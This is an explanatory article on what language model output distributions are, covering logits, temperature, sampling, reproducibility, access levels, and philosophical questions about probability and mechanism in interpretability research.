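# Language model output distributions as evidence about how a model works

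## What is a language model's output distribution, and how is it observed?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the context, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and spaces, and each model has a fixed list of them called its vocabulary. The probabilities it assigns to the whole vocabulary for a given context make up its next-token distribution. A separate procedure generates a chatbot's replies by repeatedly picking one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the network again.

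Researchers have long used these probabilities as data. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, surveyed more than 250 studies in which researchers treat the model as a black box, give it controlled inputs and infer from its outputs how it processes language. If a model gives "eats" a higher probability than "eat" after "the boy", that is some evidence that it tracks grammatical agreement. Other researchers study the model's weights and internal states directly. The two groups do not always agree on how much the outputs reveal about the model's internals, partly because "a model's probability" can refer to several different quantities.

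### From text to scores

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. In Chang and Bergen's example, "This is preposterous!" becomes six tokens, with "preposterous" split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The models they surveyed had vocabularies of about 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, that it learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the last position comes to depend on all the text before it. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

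To predict the next token, the model needs only the final hidden state at the last position. It multiplies this vector, $h$, by the unembedding matrix, $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and in some models adds a bias term $b$:

$$z = Wh + b$$

The result is one raw score, or logit, per token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, gives the example of an imaginary customer-support agent whose hidden state has two components, 1.0 and 0.5. The row for the action "lookup_order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The row for "deny_request" is (−1.0, 0), so its logit is −1.0. Real hidden states have thousands of components, but the logits are calculated the same way.

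### From scores to a chosen token

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose; at $T = 1$ it has no effect. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the middle row of the table.

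| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across tokens. Temperature doesn't change the model's logits or the ranking of tokens by probability.

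Experimenters often work with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. At temperature 1 they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, each 2.41 lower than the corresponding logit. Adding 100 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the differences between logits can be calculated from the probabilities, but their overall level cannot. The blog post *What does a language model model?* points out that the training loss therefore determines what the probabilities should be but not the absolute size of the logits.

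A separate procedure, the sampler or decoder, then picks a token. A greedy decoder always picks the most probable one. A sampling decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. In the example, a number below 0.665 selects the most probable token, one between 0.665 and 0.910 selects the second, and a higher number selects the last. Many samplers first remove the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so with k = 2 the probabilities in the example become 0.731 and 0.269. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

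Hydari and Iqbal explain that a language model's network computes deterministically when the weights, the text and the numerical conditions are held fixed, and that randomness enters when the decoder draws a token. Hardware and server load can disturb the network's computation slightly. Anyone who controls the seed of the random-number generator can repeat the draw.

### The probability of a whole text

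A model can also assign a probability to a sentence or a full answer. By the chain rule, the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_m) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

If the first token has probability 0.665 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.665 × 0.5, or about 0.33. For long strings, the product becomes too small for programs to handle, so they add log-probabilities instead, which gives the logarithm of the product. The special token that marks the end of a string matters when comparing answers of different lengths, and *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) includes it in each string. Without that token, the product is the probability that the output begins with the string, which is larger.

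*What does a language model model?* attributes the distribution over strings to the loop around the network, which feeds each chosen token back in. Strictly speaking, the network by itself defines no such distribution, and a different loop would produce a different one from the same weights. For example, sampling at temperature 0.5 makes some strings more common and others rarer without changing the network.

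Scoring one given string takes little compute, but there are too many possible strings to list them all. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000. This is a problem for studying reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Many different chains lead to the same answer, so the probability of that answer is a sum over all of them, each weighted by its own probability. No one can compute this sum exactly. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by stopping a chain at chosen points, sampling many independent continuations from each, and counting the answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, 12 is the most common answer early in the chain, but 18 later overtakes it.

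The answer token's probability at the end of a single reasoning chain measures how likely the answer is given that chain, not how often the model reaches that answer across chains. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, had models reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. After a single round, the log-probability of the next answer moved close to zero, a probability close to one. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's chains conclude "12" and the rest "18", and each chain makes its own conclusion nearly certain. The final token will then have a probability near 1 on every run, though the model answers "12" only 70 per cent of the time.

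### Computed, counted and stated probabilities

That example contains two of the quantities that people confuse. The computed next-token distribution comes from a single pass through the network and has no sampling error. A behavioural distribution is how often a model gives each kind of answer, or takes each kind of action, when an experimenter samples it repeatedly under stated conditions. It depends on those conditions. When a one-token answer is sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, the observed frequencies converge on the computed probabilities. At temperature 0.5 they converge on the sharpened probabilities, and the leading token in the example appears in 87% of samples instead of 67%.

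Counting also brings error. If the true rate is $p$ and the experimenter draws $n$ independent samples, the standard error of the observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a rate of 0.7 and 100 samples, the standard error is about 0.046, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.70 ± 0.09. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Published work sometimes uses very few. One of the methods in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) builds a distribution over survey answers from five samples at temperature 0.7, and the standard error for an even split with five samples is 0.22. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure, since something a model does once in a thousand runs will fail to appear in 100 runs about nine times out of ten. For such reasons, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing with next-token probabilities,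 where they are available, to reduce the variance of test results.

The remaining quantity is a probability that the model states in words, such as "I am 80 per cent sure". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call this verbalized confidence and compare it with the probability of the answer's own tokens. The token probability of "Paris" is the probability of producing that word next, while the stated figure is presented as the chance that Paris is correct. A model may give "Paris" a low token probability simply because it was likely to write "The capital is Paris" instead. The stated figure is also generated text, so it has a distribution of its own. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this by letting the model write as far as "0." and then reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow,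 which gives an average instead of one sampled number.

Different ways of measuring a model's probability for an outcome can give different values. In a toy experiment in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The computed probability of the token for heads was often far from the bias in the prompt. The figures were much closer when the model wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the distribution in words. Anyone reporting "the model's probability of heads" from this experiment would therefore need to specify how it was measured.

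### The model and the system around it

Users of a commercial chatbot interact with a whole system rather than the network alone. The system also includes a sampler, hidden instructions called a system prompt, and often retrieved documents, tools and filters that block some inputs or outputs. In an agent, software also parses the generated text into actions and feeds the results back. Hydari and Iqbal describe how a difference of a few tokens between two runs of their support agent can turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human, after which the runs receive different data and diverge further.

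A behavioural distribution measured through such a product describes the whole system. If the product refuses a dangerous request in all 200 trials, the refusals may come from the network's weights, the system prompt, or a filter that blocked the request before it reached the network. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore want outside evaluators to receive at least the system prompt and a list of the model's tools and permissions. They also describe access arrangements that let evaluators switch the filters off.

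### What an experimenter can see

Which of these quantities a researcher can measure depends on access. It helps to separate four levels by what is visible.

| Access level | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Sampled text | Behavioural distributions, with sampling error; stated probabilities |
| Some log-probabilities | Exact probabilities for the likeliest tokens |
| All logits | The full next-token distribution; exact comparison of any two tokens, contexts or models |
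| Weights and hidden states | Everything above, plus reading and altering the computation itself |

The more familiar labels are black-box, grey-box and white-box, but "grey-box" has no settled meaning. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses it for a model that returns the probability of its output. Charnock and colleagues extend it to include access to some internal activations and further training of the model on the evaluator's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but no access to the model's internals.

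*Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that commercial interfaces typically return log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. This limit may make almost no difference for a yes/no verdict. Recomputing the paper's scores under it changed the measure of how well they ranked cases by less than 0.0001, because YES and NO were nearly always among the top 20.

The cap is a bigger problem for the logit margin, the difference between the logits of two competing answers. The constant shared by all tokens cancels out, so the margin also equals log p(YES) − log p(NO). The margin is useful because it shows differences that are hard to see when probabilities are close to zero or one. Margins of 8 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.999994, which most tables would print as 1.00. In *Auditing the Judge*, between 68 and 96 per cent of verdicts had probabilities within 0.02 of zero or one,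 depending on the model and the test. But if NO is so improbable that it falls outside the returned window, the experimenter learns only that the margin exceeds some value. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) had this problem with a window of 100 tokens. For a model from Google's Gemma family, 84 to 99 per cent of scores were at the limit set by the window. Substituting exact values changed none of 120 decisions, even though the original margins were inexact.

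An experimenter with access to a model's weights and hidden states can observe its computation exactly and intervene at any point in it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They add that this complete low-level knowledge is not the same as understanding what the network is doing.

### Tools for comparing and looking inside

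A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. In *VERS* (2026), for example, a probe on the hidden state at layer 20 of a reasoning model predicts whether an upcoming passage of self-doubt will be useful or redundant. If a probe predicts the property well, this shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, say one about France and one about Italy, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes, for example in the logit margin between "Paris" and "Rome". A large change means that the later computation depends on the information in that state.

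KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average log of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, weighted by the first distribution, and is zero only when the two are equal. In the worked example, the KL divergence is 0.160 from the distribution at temperature 1 to the one at temperature 0.5, and 0.116 in the opposite direction, so the order has to be stated.

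AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the score orders the cases, and it can make a score look better than it is when positives are rare. Another probe in *VERS* reaches an AUC of 0.84 at spotting where a useful passage of doubt is about to start, but only about 0.5 per cent of the places it examines are positive. If the top 10 per cent of scores were flagged, at least 19 in 20 flags would be false alarms.

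*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) applies several of these measures to one small model. The model answered YES to all 1,200 logical conclusions it was shown, half of which were invalid. Its logit margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, and a probe on its hidden states reached 0.96.

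## Is the output distribution an objective property of the model?

Rewording a question or changing the temperature can change the probability a model gives to an answer. On a busy server, the probability can change even when the request stays the same. This raises the question of whether the distribution belongs to the model or is partly a product of how someone measures it. The answer depends on what "objective" means, and the word has at least four meanings here.

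A thermometer illustrates four senses of "objective". Its reading is independent of the observer if it is the same whoever looks at it. It is reproducible if measuring again under the same conditions gives the same value. It is independent of conventions if it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, such as using Celsius rather than Fahrenheit. It is true of the world if the room really is at that temperature. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is wrong about the room, but its reading is still a fact about the thermometer that anyone can check.

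The argument for calling a next-token distribution objective treats a language model as a mathematical function, as Keeling and Street (2024) do in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The weights, the context and the arithmetic together determine a single output distribution. Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute it, and two people who disagree about whether the model understands anything will get the same numbers. On this view, the property of the model is the whole mapping from contexts to distributions, and any single distribution is one value of that mapping.

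Outsiders cannot do this computation for many commercial models, so they cannot check the value, but it still exists. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return any log-probabilities.

### Prompt wording

A question to a model can take many forms. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of", the question "What country is Paris the capital of?", and the same question after worked examples about Madrid and Washington. The probability of "France" can differ across these prompts. No prompt is the official one, so it seems arbitrary to call any of these numbers the model's probability that Paris is the capital of France.

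A defender of objectivity can accept that the probabilities change with the wording, because each wording is a different input and a function can have a definite value at each input. Similarly, a bridge has an objective stiffness even though it bends differently under different loads. The objection does show that a claim about the distribution must include the context. For example, "The model gives France a probability of 0.9" is incomplete without the prompt. An experimenter who wants a result about a fact rather than one sentence expressing it can average over a set of prompts, but the choice of prompts is then part of the result.

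### One string, several token sequences

A tokenizer cuts each text in one standard way, but the vocabulary usually allows others. In an example from Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab allows four versions of the string "cab": cab, ca+b, c+ab and c+a+b. The model gives some probability to each. As Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, pointed out, language models therefore score token sequences and not strings. The probability of a string $S$ is strictly a sum over every token sequence $T$ that spells it:

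$$P(S) = \sum_{T \to S} P(T)$$

Researchers usually report only the probability of the standard tokenization. According to *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024), some developers deliberately add to the ambiguity by training the model on several tokenizations of the same text, hoping to make it more robust to noise.

The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so Chirkova and colleagues estimated each text's total probability by sampling 30 of them. They tested two small models, GPT-2 and BLOOM. Counting only the standard tokenization usually changed the log-likelihood by less than 0.5 per cent. The largest change was 2 per cent, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. For about 90 per cent of the words in a set of Wikipedia articles, the standard tokenization accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the estimated probability. The exceptions were mostly long,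 rare words such as "temnospondyls".

A small percentage difference in a log-probability can change the probability by a large factor. The gap for GPT-2 on speeches was 0.0204 bits per character. Over 1,000 characters that adds up to about 20 bits, so the full sum is more than a million times the reported figure. This hardly matters when comparing YES with NO, but it could matter when comparing two long passages if one is full of unusual words.

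Computing the exact sum over all of a string's tokenizations is also impractical in general. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the problem is #P-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. The sum still has a definite value, even when it would take too long to compute. The next-token distribution doesn't require this sum, because it is defined over tokens, with a token sequence as its context. The developers fixed the tokenizer before they trained the model, so it is as much a part of the model as the weights are. The choice of convention matters only for the probability of a string, where a careful author says whether the figure is for one tokenization or the sum over all of them.

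### Several wordings of one answer

The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the wording, since one answer can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of it may go to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", which can then score lower than "Puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

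Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on a test called OpenBookQA from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent compared with picking the most probable string, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. The corrected score measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, rather than the probability itself, and the plain probability is sometimes the better guide.

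*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings cannot change the chosen answer if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Experimenters can check whether this condition holds. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and 0.15 lies outside the list. Even if all of that 0.15 belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45.

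To get the probability of an answer, as opposed to a string, someone has to decide which strings count as that answer. Wagner and Abend write this decision as a function, $\phi$, that maps each string $w$ to an event $y$, and add up the probabilities of all the strings that map to it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{w:\,\phi(w) = y} P(w \mid x)$$

Grouping token sequences by spelling is mechanical, since anyone can check whether the tokens spell "cab", but grouping strings by meaning takes judgement, such as whether "North America's largest country" counts as "USA". Two researchers with the same weights could therefore reasonably report different probabilities for the same answer. Once they publish their grouping rules, each can recompute the other's figure, so their disagreement is about the rules rather than the model.

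### Temperature and truncation

Keeling and Street similarly argue that if a model's weights encode some degree of confidence, a distribution that also depends on the user's choice of temperature cannot be a reliable sign of it. Truncation is a worse problem, because a top-p value close to zero makes almost any model look consistent.

They reply that some settings are not arbitrary. Training compares the model's predictions with real text at a particular temperature, typically 1, so the probabilities at that temperature are the ones the model learned. Top-p sampling with p = 1 removes no tokens, so it leaves those probabilities unchanged.

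Changing the temperature, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, loses no information, provided the experimenter knows the setting and has the whole distribution. The three-token example in the previous section had probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at temperature 0.5. Taking the square root of each and rescaling them to add up to one gives back 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the values at temperature 1. Truncation can't be undone this way, because a token set to zero could have had any small probability before.

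### Different numbers from the same request

At temperature 0, decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeated requests should give identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

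The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changes in order to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, the batch size depends on traffic, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When the lab rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 completions were identical. The lab rejects the common explanation that the processors in a graphics chip finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives identical results every time.

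On this account, the result varies because it depends on other people's requests, which the user doesn't see, and not because the network behaves randomly. Removing that dependence slows the system down. In their test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34 per cent for another serving system. That system also lets users fix the random seed of each request, which makes text sampled above temperature 0 repeatable too.

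Comparing completions can make the disturbance look larger than it is. Greedy decoding turns a tiny change into a different word whenever two tokens are almost tied, and the rest of the text follows from that word. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured token probabilities instead in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on several kinds of chip, varied the other requests processed at the same time, and stopped each comparison where the texts diverged. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 varied much less between runs than those between 0.1 and 0.9, which varied noticeably. The variation in that middle range was similar for all four models.

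The formula for turning logits into probabilities explains only part of this pattern. If rounding shifts a token's logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\varepsilon$, which is $0.25\varepsilon$ at a probability of 0.5 but only $0.001\varepsilon$ at 0.999. The variation at 0.1 should therefore be about a third of that at 0.5, but Fu and colleagues found it to be largely the same across the middle range.

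Numerical precision also affects the output distribution. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The variation in the top token's probability was close to zero with 32-bit numbers, but not with the commonly used 16-bit formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the same model can produce different text at different precisions. Its remedy reduces these differences and adds less than 4 per cent delay in small batches, but it does not guarantee identical outputs.

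One can define the model's real distribution by exact arithmetic on the stored weights and treat every actual run as a measurement with a small error. The variation nearly disappears at 32 bits, as one would expect if the runs were approximating a common value. One can also count the arithmetic as part of the system, which makes more sense for claims about a deployed product, whose users receive only the 16-bit version.

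Researchers can reproduce a model's output distribution to within a measurable error. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, the log-probability of each token fluctuated around an average. The noise is small enough that outsiders with the same weights can check whether a provider is running the model correctly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that comparing 5,000 to 10,000 tokens reliably reveals a misconfigured model when the provider and the outsider use the same random seed.

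### Frequency, propensity or belief?

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is, and three of their views are relevant here. On the frequency view, it is how often something happens in a long series of trials. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. On the credence view, it is someone's degree of confidence that a statement is true.

The frequency view fits sampled text, because a behavioural distribution is a set of frequencies. It fits the computed distribution less well, because the network computes that distribution whether or not anyone samples from it. Training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the training text, but most long prompts never occurred there, so the probabilities the model computes after them have no corresponding frequencies.

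Karl Popper proposed the propensity view partly to account for the probabilities of single events. In "The Propensity Interpretation of Probability" (1959), he imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that shows six a quarter of the time, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is close to a quarter, but the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is still one sixth. He concluded that probability is a property of the conditions that produce each throw.

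A sampled token's propensity depends partly on the sampler. Greedy decoding gives the top token a propensity of 1 without changing the distribution the network computes. So the propensity belongs to the network and sampler together, in a set-up where the seed varies. With a fixed seed, the same token comes out every time, and philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic process can have propensities other than 0 and 1.

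Keeling and Street describe sampling as a weighted lottery, which suggests that the computed distribution by itself is like the allocation of tickets among the tokens. That allocation is fixed before any draw and would be the same if no draw took place. The distribution is a probability in the mathematical sense, a set of non-negative numbers that add up to one, and it becomes a propensity when someone connects a sampler to it.

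Calling an output probability a belief takes much more argument, though researchers often do it. For example, they ask a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, find a probability of 0.75 for the token "True", and report that the model is 75 per cent confident. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean this literally, because many of them want to train models to report their confidence honestly, which presupposes that the models have some confidence to report. But the 0.75 is the probability of a token, and a credence, or degree of belief, is an attitude to a proposition. The attribution could be shorthand for the output probability if researchers only attributed beliefs of the form "this token comes next", but they attribute beliefs about films, geography and logic.

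Probes can predict from hidden states, better than chance, whether a statement is true, which is some evidence that models have credences, or degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street reply that this would also be possible if the model had something like desires that happened to correlate with truth, and that information about truth need not take the form of a degree of confidence. They conclude that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, nobody has explained why the frequencies of sampled answers should reliably reflect them. The lottery description does not depend on credences, so an experimenter can use the distribution without first settling whether the model believes anything.

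### Right about the model, wrong about the world

None of this makes the output probabilities true of anything outside the model. Wagner and Abend explain why with a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A perfect model might give any of three different probabilities of "heads", depending on its task.

| Distribution | What it should match | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How often people write each outcome in such a text | Above 0.7 if writers favour heads |
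| Event | How often the coin lands each way | 0.7 |
| Response | The single answer most likely to be right | 1 |

The last row has a 1 because the aim there is to be right as often as possible. Someone who always predicts heads is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who predicts heads on a random 70 per cent of throws is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. Wagner and Abend call matching a distribution "distribution estimation" and giving the best single answer "response prediction". The initial training on large amounts of text is distribution estimation. Later training on instructions and human preferences moves the model towards response prediction, because the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution.

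A model could estimate the probabilities of text perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities for the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A high probability for "green" would be a reproducible property of such a model and a fairly accurate reflection of how people write, but it would misstate the usual color of bananas.

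The distinction affects how to interpret experiments. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities a model gave "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with those it gave when asked which word was most likely to come next. They treated a difference as a shortcoming. Wagner and Abend object that even an ideal model would give different numbers, since it should reflect how often each word occurs when completing the sentence but choose the better word when answering the question. This is a good objection to the inference, but it concerns ideal models. A real model could still fail at either task, and a gap between the probabilities would not show which one.

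They apply the same reasoning to confidence. A model meant to be accurate should give its best answer every time, whether that answer has a 60 or a 99 per cent chance of being right. So they hold that the probability of generating an answer should not be read as confidence in it. That seems right if the probability is taken at face value, but the probability may still carry information about correctness. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, for example, the logit margin helped to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones even though the model's answers did not.

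Wagner and Abend think that asking a model to state the probability of an event is the only one of these methods that aims to measure that probability. This may help explain why, in a coin experiment by Meister and colleagues, stated distributions came closer to the coin's bias than token probabilities did. But stated probabilities need not add up to one, and the order in which a prompt lists the options can bias a model's answers.

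## Is it part of the mechanism, or what the mechanism explains?

A next-token distribution can be a reproducible fact about a model without showing how the model works, just as a car's fuel consumption can be measured without opening the bonnet. People who want to know how a language model works usually look for its mechanism, so it matters whether the distribution is part of that mechanism or only the result that the mechanism explains. Philosophers of science have spent about thirty years trying to define mechanisms, mostly with examples from biology, and whether the distribution counts as part of the mechanism depends on which of their definitions is used.

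### From a starting condition to a finishing condition

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what those things do, such as binding or rotating. One of their examples is how a nerve cell loses its resting charge. At the start, the inside of the cell is negative relative to the outside. A spreading electrical change pushes on charged parts of the sodium channels in the cell's membrane, and these parts rotate and open a pore. The charges lining the pore let sodium ions flow into the cell. The process finishes with more sodium inside the cell and a higher voltage across its membrane.

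A complete description of a mechanism leaves no gaps between its stages. If a biologist draws an arrow from A to B but can't say what activity it stands for, the explanation is incomplete at that point.

One pass through a language model has the same form. It starts with the context and the weights, continues through the layers, and finishes with the next-token distribution. On this account, a full description of the mechanism includes the distribution as its last stage. Machamer and colleagues also use the finishing condition to tell one mechanism from another, along with the entities, the activities and the mechanism's functional role. But they idealise this condition, describing the nerve-cell process as ending with an increase in sodium rather than an exact concentration. A shift in one probability from 0.90 to 0.91 would therefore hardly make a different mechanism.

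They think "output" is a misleading name for the finishing condition because it suggests that something comes out, and in their example the sodium goes in. The word suits a language model better, since the distribution passes from the network to the sampler. They also say it is "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by such things as its inputs, outputs and changes of state. A list of contexts and distributions would describe only the first and last stages.

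### The phenomenon and the parts

Craver's later work distinguishes more sharply between the phenomenon that scientists want to explain and the parts that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) adapts a diagram from his 2007 book that shows the phenomenon, a whole system doing something, above the system's parts and their activities. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and a part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to that phenomenon. Suppose a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and researchers want to know why. The mechanism would include components that register that "keys" is plural, but not components that affect only the choice between a comma and a full stop.

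The output distribution is what the mechanism explains, not part of the mechanism. A complete list of a network's distributions would be what Craver and Kaplan call a phenomenal model, which describes a mechanism's inputs, outputs and modulating factors, but not its internal causal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of explaining a powder's effects by its "hallucinogenic virtue", which only restates that the powder causes hallucinations. A real explanation has to match at least some of its variables to parts of the system and their causal relations, though it can leave out most of the detail.

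Outputs can still support another kind of causal explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished explaining an event by its causal history from explaining it by its underlying structure. Heating a balloon explains why it expands, even to someone who knows nothing about molecules, while the motion of the molecules explains why heating has that effect. Likewise, if an experimenter changes "keys" to "key" and the probability of "are" falls, the change of word explains the fall, but the experiment doesn't show how the network computed the lower probability.

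The disagreement between the two accounts is fairly small, and Craver contributed to both. Machamer and colleagues also hold that the earlier stages of a mechanism explain how its finishing condition came about. The encyclopedia treats the diagram of a whole and its parts as interchangeable with one that runs from input to output, with the parts in between. On both accounts, the mechanism explains the distribution, but they differ on whether the distribution counts as the mechanism's last stage.

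### Marr's levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing a system that processes information. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise them, a computational description covers what the system computes, for what purpose, and why that computation suits the purpose. An algorithmic description covers how the system represents the information and what procedure it follows. An implementation description covers how physical hardware carries out the procedure.

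For example, two people might check whether 738 is divisible by 9. One adds up the digits and gets 18, which is a multiple of 9, so 738 is too. The other divides 738 by 9 and gets exactly 82. They compute the same thing by different algorithms, and either person could use paper or a calculator.

The next-token distribution belongs at the computational level because it specifies what the network computes for each context. It only partly describes that level, since a list of probabilities leaves out the purpose of the computation. Training supplies part of that purpose by rewarding the network for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level, and they want explanations at the other two levels.

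### What "mechanistic" means

Many researchers who study the internals of neural networks call their field mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight the pixels most important to a decision. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four ways people now use the term.

| Use | What counts as mechanistic |
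|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms linking input to output through a model's intermediate representations |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that grew up around the term |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models |

The narrow technical definition rules out behavioural tests, and also probes that find only a correlation. It includes the explanation of how a model continues "ABABA" with "B", in which some attention heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that came after it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This explanation would not meet that definition, because it doesn't show how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

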